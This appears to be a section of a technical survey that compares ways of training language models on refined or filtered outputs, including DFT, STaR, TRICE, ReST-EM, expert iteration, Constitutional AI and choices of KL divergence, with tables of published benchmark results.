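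*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which needs no source probabilities. The paper rewrites the fine-tuning update as a reinforcement learning update and finds an extra factor of 1/π, where π is the model's probability of the output. This factor becomes huge when the output is unlikely, so DFT cancels it by multiplying the loss on each token by the token's current probability. After DFT on 100,000 mathematics solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 31.6% across five tests, compared with 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 15.9% before fine-tuning.

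The change also alters what the policy should converge to. For whole outputs, the DFT update maximises the chance that the policy's answer exactly matches a random answer from the training set, which is highest when the policy always gives the most common answer. If a training set contained C and D in the ratio 98 to 2, ordinary fine-tuning would reproduce that ratio, while an ideal DFT policy would write only C.

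In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) found that DFT drifts far from the original model and does badly on some subjects. Their remedy, ASFT, adds a penalty for moving away from that model. The table gives average scores, in per cent, for LLaMA-2-7B on medicine and code, and for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. DAPO is a reinforcement learning method.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Code |
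|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 31.4 | 12.6 | 20.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 19.2 | 26.4 |
| iw-SFT | 33.0 or 36.3 | – | 25.7 |
| DFT | 26.0 or 29.2 | 26.0 | 19.8 |
| ASFT | 42.0 | 30.5 | 27.0 |
| DAPO | 42.3 | – | – |

Zhu and colleagues give two different medical scores for both iw-SFT and DFT without explaining why. ASFT's advantage is large in medicine and mathematics but slight in code, and it also depends on the model. On the medical questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.3% before training, 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 65.9% after ASFT, so the penalty mostly prevented damage in this case. iw-SFT has no clear lead over ordinary fine-tuning in these tests, and *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also reports that iw-SFT performs worse than that paper's own method.

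DFT's bound is not always tighter than the ordinary one, although Zhu and colleagues claim to prove that it is strictly tighter whenever the policy gives the training examples unequal probabilities. Their proof leaves out terms that depend on the weights but not on the policy. These terms can be ignored when maximising one bound, but they matter when comparing two. At the start of training on the policy's own accepted outputs, for example, the ordinary bound is exact, so no bound can be tighter. If the filter accepts only C and D, the ordinary bound is 0.10, the true chance of success, and DFT's is −1.38. DFT's good results in mathematics therefore need another explanation.

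A different line of work also trains on failures. If failed outputs get a weight of −1, the objective has no maximum, because the policy can improve it forever by pushing the probability of one failure towards zero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) gives successes their full weight and multiplies the weight of each failure by π/q, capped at 1. If a failure's probability has fallen from 0.7 when it was sampled to 0.07, its weight is a tenth as large. On two sets of mathematics problems, this method kept improving the policy after simpler ones had stalled or collapsed. Combined with careful data selection, it brought 8-billion-parameter models up to the level of a 70-billion-parameter model.

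ILF could apply this idea to first attempts. The policy generated them, so their probabilities are known, unlike those of refinements. But a first attempt and its refinement often share most of their text, so penalising the whole attempt would also penalise the parts worth keeping.

Weights can also vary by prompt rather than by output. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) has the model try each problem twice and weights the expert's solution by the fraction of attempts that fail. ILF for code similarly continues only with tasks the policy has failed. On MATH-500, Qwen3-1.7B scored 56.4% before training, 52.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, 57.4% after fine-tuning with these weights and 59.4% after GRPO.

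### Reweighting and refining

All of these methods reweight existing samples, whereas refinement changes which outputs are sampled. Suppose a correct program has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the policy and 1 in 10 under the refiner. In theory, exponential weighting at T = 0.5 would make it the most likely program after five rounds. But a first round of 100 samples would have only a 1% chance of containing a copy to weight. Ten refinements would contain one copy on average. In the code experiment, filtering the policy's own attempts would have left no training data, because Chen and colleagues kept only tasks that the policy had failed every time.

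Reweighting is less likely to reduce variety than fine-tuning on refinements. In the example, three rounds of exponential weighting raised D from 0.020 to 0.179, while one round of fine-tuning on refinements lowered it to 0.016.

The two approaches can in principle be combined, since the template allows any weight with any source. But weights that favour likely outputs would probably work poorly on refinements. A refinement is useful because of the parts the policy wouldn't have written, such as the line that removes negative numbers from a list. If the policy gives a token in that line a probability of 0.01, DFT reduces its influence to a hundredth of what it has in ordinary fine-tuning. The medical results in the table fit this concern, since the model had to learn new facts and DFT left it worse than before. None of these studies trained on refinements, so the combination still needs a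 direct test.

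## How does it compare with expert iteration and self-taught reasoning?

Like ILF, expert iteration and self-taught reasoning use a procedure that produces better outputs than the policy alone, then train the policy to imitate those outputs. Expert iteration gets them from a search that looks several moves ahead, while self-taught reasoning gets some of them from the policy itself after showing it the correct answer. Showing the policy the answer is the closest of these techniques to refine-then-imitate training because the answer, like a critique, guides the writing of a training example but doesn't appear in the policy's training input.

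### Search as the teacher

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The policy, called the *apprentice*, is a neural network that gives a probability to every legal move. The *expert* is a tree search that simulates thousands of continuations from a position, choosing moves more often if they have gone well in earlier simulations.

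1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The search analyses each position, using the apprentice's probabilities to decide which moves to explore first.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict the search's choice from the position alone.
4. The new apprentice replaces the old one inside the search, which makes the expert stronger in the next round.

The apprentice can be trained on only the search's preferred move or on the share of simulations the search spent on each move. If the search runs 10,000 simulations and spends 6,000 on move A, 3,500 on B and 500 on C, the first target is A and the second is the shares 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. Anthony and colleagues trained a network on each kind of target, and the two predicted the search's preferred move about equally well. But the network trained on shares was 50 Elo points stronger, equivalent to winning about 57%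 of games against the other. ILF for summaries resembles training on only the preferred move, since it stores only the best refinement even if another scored almost as well.

The loop works because the policy and the search improve each other. With a trained network added, the search won 97% of games against the plain version, while doubling the number of simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. Apprentices from late in training comfortably beat experts from early in training. ILF for summaries had only part of this loop, since its refiner never changed.

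Two details of expert iteration are relevant to ILF's trouble with repeated rounds. Anthony and colleagues got much better results by pooling moves from successive rounds than by discarding the old ones, and pooling three rounds also gave the only clear gain in the ILF experiment. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program whose developers arrived at the same algorithm independently, adopted a new expert only if it beat the current one. Anthony and colleagues did not find this check necessary for Hex, but it could be worth the extra work in ILF, where a round isn't guaranteed to improve the policy.

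*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classifies expert iteration as approximate policy iteration, which alternates between improving a policy and fitting a network to the improved version. Criticism, rewriting and selection could also serve as the improvement step. The two procedures differ in how they measure improvement, because every simulated game of Hex ends in a win or a loss, but no rule determines which of two summaries is better.

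### Amplification without a reward

Iterated amplification has the same structure as expert iteration but needs no external reward. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for tasks that people can neither perform nor judge unaided. A person breaks a question into smaller ones, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer from the original question alone. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the imitative version as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), a person who answers questions with access to M.

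At first the model answers at random, so the person is effectively working alone. Once the model learns to answer the easiest questions, the person can rely on it for those and answer harder ones. How the person divides questions and combines answers implicitly sets the standard for a good answer. ILF for summaries also relies on human judgement, since the critic decides what counts as a fault. But the critic comments on a finished attempt, so ILF needs a model that can already produce something worth correcting.

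Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A hand-written program took the person's place. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the true answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The experiment shows that the loop can be stable without a reward, but it doesn't test whether people can divide up realistic questions.

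### Self-taught reasoning

*STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar loop to written reasoning. It starts with a language model, a set of questions with known answers, and a few examples of reasoning. The model learns to imitate *rationales*, which are short explanations that end in an answer.

1. The model writes a rationale and an answer for each question.
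2. If the answer is right, the rationale goes into the training set.
3. If it is wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer marked in the prompt.
4. If the new rationale ends in the correct answer, it goes into the training set with the hint removed from the input.
5. The original model is the starting point for fine-tuning on the whole set, and the fine-tuned model writes the rationales for the next round.

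One question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the options include a fruit basket and a grocery cart. The hint is the word "CORRECT" next to the grocery cart option. A suitable rationale explains that the answer should be the place where people put groceries before checking out. The policy is then trained to produce this explanation from the question and the unmarked options.

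Without step 3, the model learns only from questions it can already answer, and improvement ends when it stops solving new ones. Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling more varied rationales instead of giving hints. This consistently produced worse models than using neither method, because more of the right answers came with bad reasoning.

They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The table gives its accuracy on CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and GSM8K (school math problems).

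| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of reasoning in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR with hints came close to the 73.0% accuracy of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. Hints added 3.7 points, roughly two standard errors. They also raised the share of training questions the model could answer without a hint by the end to 78.2%, compared with 69.7% in the version that never used hints. Hinted rationales covered another 8.5% of the training questions.

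On GSM8K, hinted rationales covered only 0.5% of the training questions, or about 37 problems. The 0.6-point gain amounts to eight test problems, and the version with hints also trained for ten more rounds. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether hints help with mathematics. In a separate test on addition, hints let the model learn sums of several lengths at once, while without them it generally had to master shorter sums first.

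### The answer in place of the critique

STaR's hinted step closely matches refine-then-imitate training. In both, the policy fails at a question, extra information makes a good output more likely, a test accepts or rejects the result, and training leaves the extra information out. Zelikman and colleagues describe the hinted model as a proposal distribution, which is the role refinements have in ILF.

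Unlike a critique, the hint is the same whatever mistake the model made. STaR doesn't show the model its failed rationale, so the second attempt starts afresh instead of repairing the first. This avoids one source of ILF's bias towards small edits. But the hint gives only the correct answer, without explaining how to fix the output as a critique can. The model can also copy that answer, so the test in step 4 checks less than unit tests do.

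STaR also keeps the policy's unaided successes. Let G be the policy's chance of answering a question correctly, h its distribution over rationales after seeing the answer a, and c(y) a filter equal to 1 if y ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise. STaR always takes the most likely next token, but if it sampled at random, its training distribution for the question would be

proportional to c(y) · [ π(y | x) + (1 − G) · h(y | x, a) ]

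The first term comes from unaided successes and the second from hinted attempts after a failure. If G is 0.1 and 80% of hinted attempts end in the right answer, hinted rationales make up 88% of the training distribution. When G reaches 0.9, they make up only 8%, so the hint has less influence as the policy improves. In the ILF code experiment, by contrast, the policy trained only on repairs to tasks it had failed. Adding its successes on other tasks would take little extra work and might help it keep solving those tasks.

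Hints also make it possible to calculate the exact importance weights. Each STaR question has one fixed hint, so the model's own token probabilities give h directly, whereas q in ILF is hard to calculate. Zelikman and colleagues didn't use these weights, however.

### Reasoning as a latent variable

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, did try such weights. They treat the rationale as a *latent variable*, an unobserved step between question and answer, and maximise log G averaged over questions. The ideal training distribution is the policy's own rationales restricted to those that reach the right answer, which is the exact E-step from the earlier section on Bayesian inference. To sample it from hinted rationales, each one needs the weight

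c(y) · π(y | x) / h(y | x, a)

Training with these weights sometimes produced empty rationales. The hinted model tends to give its own rationales a higher probability than the unhinted policy does, and the difference compounds over tokens. If each token is 5% more likely with the hint, a 20-token rationale has a weight of 0.38 and a 200-token one has a weight of 0.00006. In theory, rare rationales with very large weights offset these small weights, but small samples seldom contain them, so the model learned to write shorter and shorter rationales.

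Careful tuning sometimes prevented this, but then the hinted model learned to reason as if it had no hint and copy in the correct answer at the end. In one run, the KL divergence between the hinted and unhinted models was about 0.6 over the reasoning and 42.5 over the final answer.

Restoring ILF's missing weights could also create a preference for short texts when weighting refinements, because that preference comes from the ratio itself. A fixed refiner might avoid the most severe effects, since Phan and colleagues were also using the weights to train the hinted model.

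Their own method, TRICE, avoids the ratio by using hints only to get started.

1. Write one hinted rationale for each question and store it.
2. For a batch of questions, sample new rationales from the current policy without hints.
3. Replace a stored rationale whenever the new one reaches the right answer.
4. Train on the stored rationales that reach the right answer, then return to step 2.

If the policy stayed fixed, the stored rationales would gradually approach the ideal distribution. Replacing a stored rationale takes 1/G attempts on average, so a hinted rationale lasts about two attempts on a question the policy answers correctly half the time and about a hundred on one it answers correctly 1% of the time. The full version also subtracts part of each new sample's training signal, which reduces noise and lets the policy learn from wrong rationales.

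Maximising log G instead of G also gives hard questions more relative weight. Zelikman and colleagues derive STaR as an approximate way to maximise G, which makes a question's influence proportional to G. A question that the policy answers correctly 1% of the time therefore counts a fiftieth as much as one it answers correctly half the time. Taking the logarithm removes this factor of G.

Phan and colleagues compared the methods using PaLM 2-M, a mid-sized Google model. They trained a set of vectors placed before the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. Rejection sampling here means generating several rationales without hints at each step and training on the correct ones. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of 27 reasoning tasks.

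| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6% | 77.9% |
| TRICE without the subtraction | 67.8% | 72.8% |
| TRICE | 72.8% | 74.7% |

TRICE did best on BIG-Bench Hard but not on GSM8K, although the paper's discussion says that it outperforms rejection sampling on both. STaR did worst on both. It never found a valid rationale for about 20% of the GSM8K training questions, and on most BIG-Bench Hard tasks it learned to reproduce its stored rationales almost word for word. Each of those tasks had only about 150 training questions, and STaR trained many times on one rationale per question. ILF also stores one output per prompt, so it could lead to the same memorisation on a small dataset.

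### Expectation-maximisation without hints

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, don't use hints. In preliminary experiments, they found that hints greatly increased the number of correct answers with faulty reasoning. Their method, ReST-EM, explicitly formulates the loop as expectation-maximisation. The E-step samples solutions from the current policy and keeps the correct ones, and the M-step fine-tunes on them.

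The practical version departs from this slightly. Singh and colleagues sampled from the 40 most likely tokens at a temperature of 0.7, which favours solutions that already have a high probability under the policy. They also kept at most ten solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate. Like STaR, ReST-EM starts each round of fine-tuning from the original model. Continuing from the previous round's model gave similar results on APPS, a set of programming problems, but transferred much less well to a different programming test.

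On MATH, a set of competition problems, the larger PaLM 2-L scored 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples. As with other filters, the small advantage of repeating rounds must come from generalisation across problems. On APPS, performance fell in the second round, which Singh and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a training set a third the size of MATH's.

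ReST-EM also helps explain why training on ILF's refinements worked as well as training on better human answers. Singh and colleagues trained on one solution to each of about 5,000 MATH questions, written either by a person or by the model. The model's solutions worked better, which supports the idea that outputs close to the policy's own are easier to learn from. However, the smaller PaLM 2-S improved more when trained on PaLM 2-L's solutions than on its own, and the larger model had solved more of the questions. Solutions less like the policy's own can therefore be worth using if they cover problems it can't solve. A strong refiner could help ILF in the same way.

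### Training without selection

The supervised stage of Constitutional AI uses critiques and rewrites but has no selection step. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) began with a model trained to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The model then criticises its answer as an invasion of privacy and rewrites it to advise against the idea. Each critique follows one of 16 written principles, drawn at random.

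The researchers repeated this four times for each of 182,831 prompts, producing about 730,000 revisions. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on revisions from all four steps and on ordinary helpful answers. They did not use a score to select revisions, so every revision had the same weight. In the formal reading, this corresponds to an infinite temperature T, and an unrestricted policy would match the revisions exactly as written.

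Repeated revision partly makes up for the lack of selection. Based on scores from a separate model trained on human preferences, each successive revision was less harmful on average, but also less helpful. Training on all four steps loses some of the reduction in harmfulness because it includes the earlier revisions as well as the last.

Bai and colleagues found that critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and that large models revised their outputs almost as well without them. The request to remove harmful content already contains most of the information the model needs. In ILF, a critique often identifies a fault specific to one output, so leaving it out should reduce the quality of the refinement more.

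Without critiques, this stage comes close to *context distillation*, which trains a model to behave as though an instruction were still in its prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) defines the loss as

KL( π0(y | C), π(y) )

where π0 is the original model and C is the instruction. This is forward KL, as in ILF, but the target is the instructed model itself and no reward is involved. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) uses the same arrangement to train models on the contents of their prompts, with one language model as both teacher and student.

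Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, measured how much of an instruction's effect remains after distillation. On ten language tasks, scored by overlap with reference answers, the model scored 43.4 with instructions and examples in the prompt and 9.0 without them. After distillation, it scored 34.7 without them, recovering about three-quarters of the difference. Snell and colleagues say the teacher's performance is generally an upper limit on the student's. In ILF, a model that imitates perfectly has the same limit, but selecting refinements raises it by removing the worse ones before training.

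An instruction that is the same for every prompt should also be easier to train into the policy than critiques, because the policy can learn one general change in behaviour, such as declining to give harmful advice. To benefit from critiques, it has to learn which faults to avoid on each prompt without seeing a critique.

### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

Imitation loops can learn faster than reinforcement learning when the teacher finds outputs that the policy wouldn't produce. Anthony and colleagues compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes moves more likely after wins and less likely after losses. Both started from the same network. For the same number of network evaluations, expert iteration produced stronger players, and its results varied little from run to run.

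The advantage disappears when the teacher only filters the policy's own outputs. Le Roux and colleagues tested this in 2025 by removing wrong solutions from their training data to imitate STaR and ReST-EM. They used Llama 3 8B with 16 solutions to each GSM8K problem. Training on correct solutions alone was stable but gave substantially lower accuracy than their reinforcement learning method, which also learns from wrong solutions.

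Accuracy was highest when correct solutions had only 10% to 20% of the weight. In a version with repeated rounds, keeping one correct solution per problem and filling the rest of the batch with wrong ones gave 79.6% on GSM8K, compared with 75.4% for a random mixture. This technique helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were scarce. Critiques should be most valuable in that situation, since they can supply correct outputs that the policy rarely finds. However, all the solutions in the main comparison came from the model before training, so the study doesn't show how filtering compares with reinforcement learning that constantly draws new samples.

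*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys work from 2023 to 2025 and finds a shift towards training that combines the two. One of the methods it describes, ReLIFT, alternates reinforcement learning with imitation on the hardest questions. Another switches to imitation whenever the policy's success rate falls below a threshold. Refinements would fit into either scheme. The policy could learn by reinforcement on tasks it sometimes solves, and by imitating critique-guided refinements on those it doesn't.

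Constitutional AI already divides the work in a similar way. Its supervised stage moves the model towards harmless answers so that the later reinforcement learning needs less exploration. In comparisons, people judged the final model significantly more harmless than the one trained only on revisions.

### The methods side by side

The table uses the weighted-imitation template from the previous section. Each expression in its last column is rescaled to sum to one and assumes perfect fine-tuning on unlimited samples. The ILF entry also assumes that refinements from different critiques are compared with each other, and the STaR entry assumes random sampling.

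| Method | Where samples come from | How they are weighted | What the trained policy does not see | What an unrestricted policy would match after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILF | A refiner that reads the first attempt and its critique | 1 for the selected refinement, 0 for the others | The first attempt and the critique | Roughly q · exp(R/T) at a low T |
| Reward-weighted regression | The current policy | R, or exp(R/T) | Nothing is hidden | π · R, or π · exp(R/T) |
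| Filtered behaviour cloning | Any collection of outputs | 1 if accepted, 0 if not | Usually nothing | The collection, restricted to accepted outputs |
| Expert iteration | A tree search guided by the policy | By each move's share of the simulations | The search | The search's move shares in each position |
| STaR | The policy, with the answer as a hint after a failure | 1 if the final answer is right, 0 if not | The hint | c · [π + (1 − G) · h] |
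| Constitutional AI, supervised stage | The starting model's revisions of its own answers | All equally | The first answer, the principles and the critiques | The average distribution of revisions over the four steps |

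## Does it matter which way the divergence runs and whose outputs are sampled?

ILF trains the policy with forward KL on a refiner's text, while KL-penalised reinforcement learning uses reverse KL on the policy's own outputs. The direction of the divergence and the source of the text are separate choices, and later methods combine them differently. The direction matters when the policy can't represent the target distribution or when training stops early, but the target usually has more influence on which good outputs the trained policy still produces. In the one close comparison from 2026, having a critique-conditioned teacher rescore the policy's own text worked better than imitating the teacher's rewrites.

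### A policy that can't match both peaks

Suppose a task has two correct programs, and the target gives each a probability of 0.5. One uses the name `nums` for its input in both the header and the body, and the other uses `lst` in both. Suppose also that the policy picks the header name and the body name independently. If it sometimes writes each correct program, it must also sometimes mix the names, and a program with mixed names crashes. The table shows the best such policy under each divergence.

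| Fitted by | `nums` twice | `lst` twice | Mixed names | Forward KL(p*, π) | Reverse KL(π, p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 | infinite |
| Reverse KL | 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 0.69 |

The forward fit produces both correct programs, but half of its samples crash. The reverse fit always produces a working program, but only the one that uses `nums` (it could equally well have kept `lst` instead). *TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets* (2022) shows the same pattern in policies that learn from recorded actions. When the distribution of those actions has two peaks, forward KL leads the policy to choose many actions that never occur in the data.

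A real language model chooses each token in light of the earlier ones, so it would have no trouble with this target. If a policy can represent its target, both divergences are zero at the same point, and the direction affects only the route there. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) derives the two gradients in terms of logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. One training step raises the logit of output y in proportion to

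forward: p*(y) − π(y)

reverse: π(y) · [ KL(π, p*) − log( π(y) / p*(y) ) ]

In the example with four summaries, the target without a base at T = 0.5 gives C and D probabilities of 0.399 each, while the untrained policy gives them 0.08 and 0.02. The forward KL step raises D's logit slightly more than C's (0.38 against 0.32), while the reverse KL step raises C's almost three times as much as D's (0.26 against 0.09). The reverse step for each output is proportional to the policy's probability of that output, so the logit of an output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would hardly change. Critiques are most useful for finding outputs that the policy rarely produces, which is a reason to prefer forward KL for learning from refinements.

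### Does forward KL preserve diversity?

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) takes the common view that forward KL preserves diversity and reverse KL destroys it. It calls forward KL the ideal solution, but says ordinary reinforcement learning can't use it because nobody can sample from the target. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that this view applies poorly to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the diversity of the trained policy depends mainly on the target, which the reward, the base distribution and the temperature determine.

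Their argument starts from the ratio between two outputs under the target:

p*(y1) / p*(y2) = [ base(y1) / base(y2) ] · exp( (R(y1) − R(y2)) / T )

At low temperatures, small differences in reward produce large differences in probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* uses T = 0.001 as an example. At that temperature, an output that scores 0.01 more than another is about 22,000 times as likely if their base probabilities are equal. When two outputs have equal rewards, the target keeps the ratio of their base probabilities, as with C and D earlier, so a policy that matches the target perfectly can still rarely produce good outputs that were rare under the base.

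Switching the penalty to forward KL doesn't fix this. The objective becomes average reward minus T · KL(base, π). *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) works out the best policy for it, which is

π(y) = T · base(y) / (λ − R(y))

where λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The table applies both penalties to the four summaries, with the untrained policy as the base.

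| Policy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Best under a reverse KL penalty, T = 0.5 | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.298 | 0.075 |
| Best under a forward KL penalty, T = 0.5 | 0.319 | 0.167 | 0.411 | 0.103 |
| Best under either penalty, T → 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| Best under a reverse KL penalty with D's reward raised, T = 0.5 | 0.289 | 0.224 | 0.244 | 0.244 |

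C stays four times as likely as D under either penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good outputs that have a low base probability until they are as likely as a good output with a high base probability. The last row shows this remedy, which adds T · log 4, or 0.69, to D's reward. They report that it improved both quality and diversity in language models and molecule-design models, with either penalty.

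A forward KL penalty helps to define the target, whereas a forward KL fit, as in ILF, approximates a target that is already defined. Much of the evidence for the common summary concerns penalties. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that a reverse KL penalty led to a single style of solution, while a forward KL penalty led to several. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that a reverse KL penalty worked better on mathematics with a small Qwen model, probably because the forward penalty kept the outputs more varied than was useful. These results are compatible because more varied outputs can be less accurate.

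### Fits between forward and reverse KL

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, held the target fixed and varied how the model was fitted to it. Their target is the starting model with all wrong answers removed, so correct answers keep their relative probabilities. It is the zero-temperature limit of the reward-tilted target with the starting model as base. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that forward KL to this target is well defined, but reverse KL can't be used directly because it is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a wrong answer.

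Kruszewski and colleagues therefore used *α-divergences*, a family that runs from forward KL (α near 0) to reverse KL (α near 1). The policy writes its own answers, and each correct one counts in proportion to

( p*(y) / π(y) )^(1 − α)

If the policy writes a correct proof at a sixteenth of its target frequency, then at α = 0.25 that proof counts 8 times as much as one already at its target frequency. At α = 0.999 the two proofs count almost equally, and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning on right and wrong answers.

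They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and tested it on 200 held-out problems with 256 attempts each. The model trained at α = 0.25 solved the most problems at least once, and training still improved its success rate on single attempts. At α = 0.999 the model did about as well as GRPO or better. GRPO made many problems of medium difficulty easy, but the model it trained could no longer solve some hard ones, and by 16 attempts per problem the untrained model solved more problems. On one problem, the GRPO-trained model produced 16 identical proofs.

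Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the divergence, not the target, causes the loss of diversity. This appears to contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, but the two groups use different standards. Kruszewski and colleagues want to keep the base model's proportions, so if two good outputs go from an 80/20 split to 100/0, that counts as a loss. GX-Chen and colleagues want good outputs to be about equally likely, so even staying at 80/20 is a failure. Both problems can occur in the same training run.

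The Lean results also show that a method can keep most of its coverage without changing the direction of the divergence. GRPO with a strong KL penalty, which is a reverse KL method, did so while improving single attempts. The experiment covers one model and one task, and Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the divergences lead to different final policies or only to different paths during training.

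The path training takes can cause collapse on its own. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning with no KL penalty and the same reward for every correct solution. In an idealised model, the correct solution that starts out most likely eventually gets all the probability. If only C and D count as correct summaries, C appears in four times as many samples as D, so training raises C's logit four times as much and its lead grows.

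ILF avoids this problem within a round, because maximum likelihood stops changing the policy once the policy reproduces the frequencies in the training set. But ILF still faces the problem that GX-Chen and colleagues describe, because the policy learns the refiner's strong preference for C over D.

### RL from Text Feedback

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, tested how to weight refinements. In their set-up, called RL from Text Feedback (RLTF), the policy attempts a problem, a critic comments, and the policy itself writes the refinement. Both versions receive a reward, but only the quality of first attempts counts in the final evaluation. Their first method, self-distillation, trains the policy on refinements by raising the average of

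[ π(y | x) / ref(y) ] · A(x, y), over refinements y

Here ref(y) is a reference probability that stays fixed during each update, and A is the reward or a quantity derived from it. Different choices of ref and A give different methods.

| Method | ref(y) | A(x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact importance weighting | The refiner's probability, π(y given x, y0, f) | The reward |
| ILF with right-or-wrong rewards | The policy's current probability, π(y given x) | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
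| RLTF self-distillation | The policy's current probability, π(y given x) | The reward minus the average reward of the first attempts |

In the last two rows, the ratio equals 1 when the update is made, but its gradient equals that of log π(y | x), so the update is fine-tuning weighted by A. ILF is the special case that trains on correct refinements and gives incorrect ones zero weight.

Exact weighting is possible here even though q, the distribution of refinements averaged over first attempts and critiques, is unknown. Weighting a refinement requires only its probability given the attempt and critique that produced it, which the network can calculate. The estimate is still correct on average, provided that no critique reduces the probability of an output the policy might write to zero. The same method would work for ILF's original weights if the refiner's token probabilities were available.

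With exact weights, the refinements estimate the average reward of the policy's own outputs, and their gradient is an unbiased estimate of the usual reinforcement learning gradient. But this correction also cancels the critique's effect on average. For the four summaries, the weights π/q are 3.5 for A, 0.67 for B, 0.16 for C and 2 for D. They bring the average reward of the refinements down from 0.65 to 0.20, the untrained policy's own average. (ILF's derivation has p* in the numerator instead of π, so its weights would not do this.)

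The weights are also extremely variable. On AIME 2024, Song and colleagues measured the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probabilities with and without the critique. It averaged 0.129 per token, a factor of about 1.14, and 142 over a whole answer, a factor of about 10^62. With ratios this large, a handful of answers would dominate any batch. They tried limiting the ratios to a narrow range, but training was still less stable than with no weights at all, so they dropped the weights. Scheurer and colleagues had dropped theirs by assuming that q was constant. Song and colleagues give a better reason, which is that dropping the weights biases the result but does less harm than the variance.

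Song and colleagues also change the baseline subtracted from the reward, using the average reward of the first attempts instead of the usual GRPO choice, which would be the average reward of the refinements in the group. With the usual baseline, if all eight refinements of a problem are right, each gets a weight of zero and the policy learns nothing, even if all its first attempts were wrong. If each refinement has a 95% chance of being right, this happens 66% of the time. With the first-attempt baseline, a right refinement gets a weight of zero only if all the first attempts were right too. If one first attempt in eight was right, a right refinement gets a weight of 0.875 and a wrong one gets −0.125.

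The formal reading of ILF does not cover this method, because the method uses negative weights and no distribution is the best fit to data with negative weights. Correct refinements for the same problem get equal weights, so the policy still learns the refiner's preferences among them.

The learner was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the critic was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The table shows the quality of first attempts after training. Scores are percentages, except on the two writing tests, which use a scale of 1 to 10. Feedback modelling is the researchers' second method, which trains the policy to predict the critique alongside ordinary reinforcement learning.

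| Test | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, attempt and rewrite | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO problems | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024, trained on DAPO problems | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
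| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

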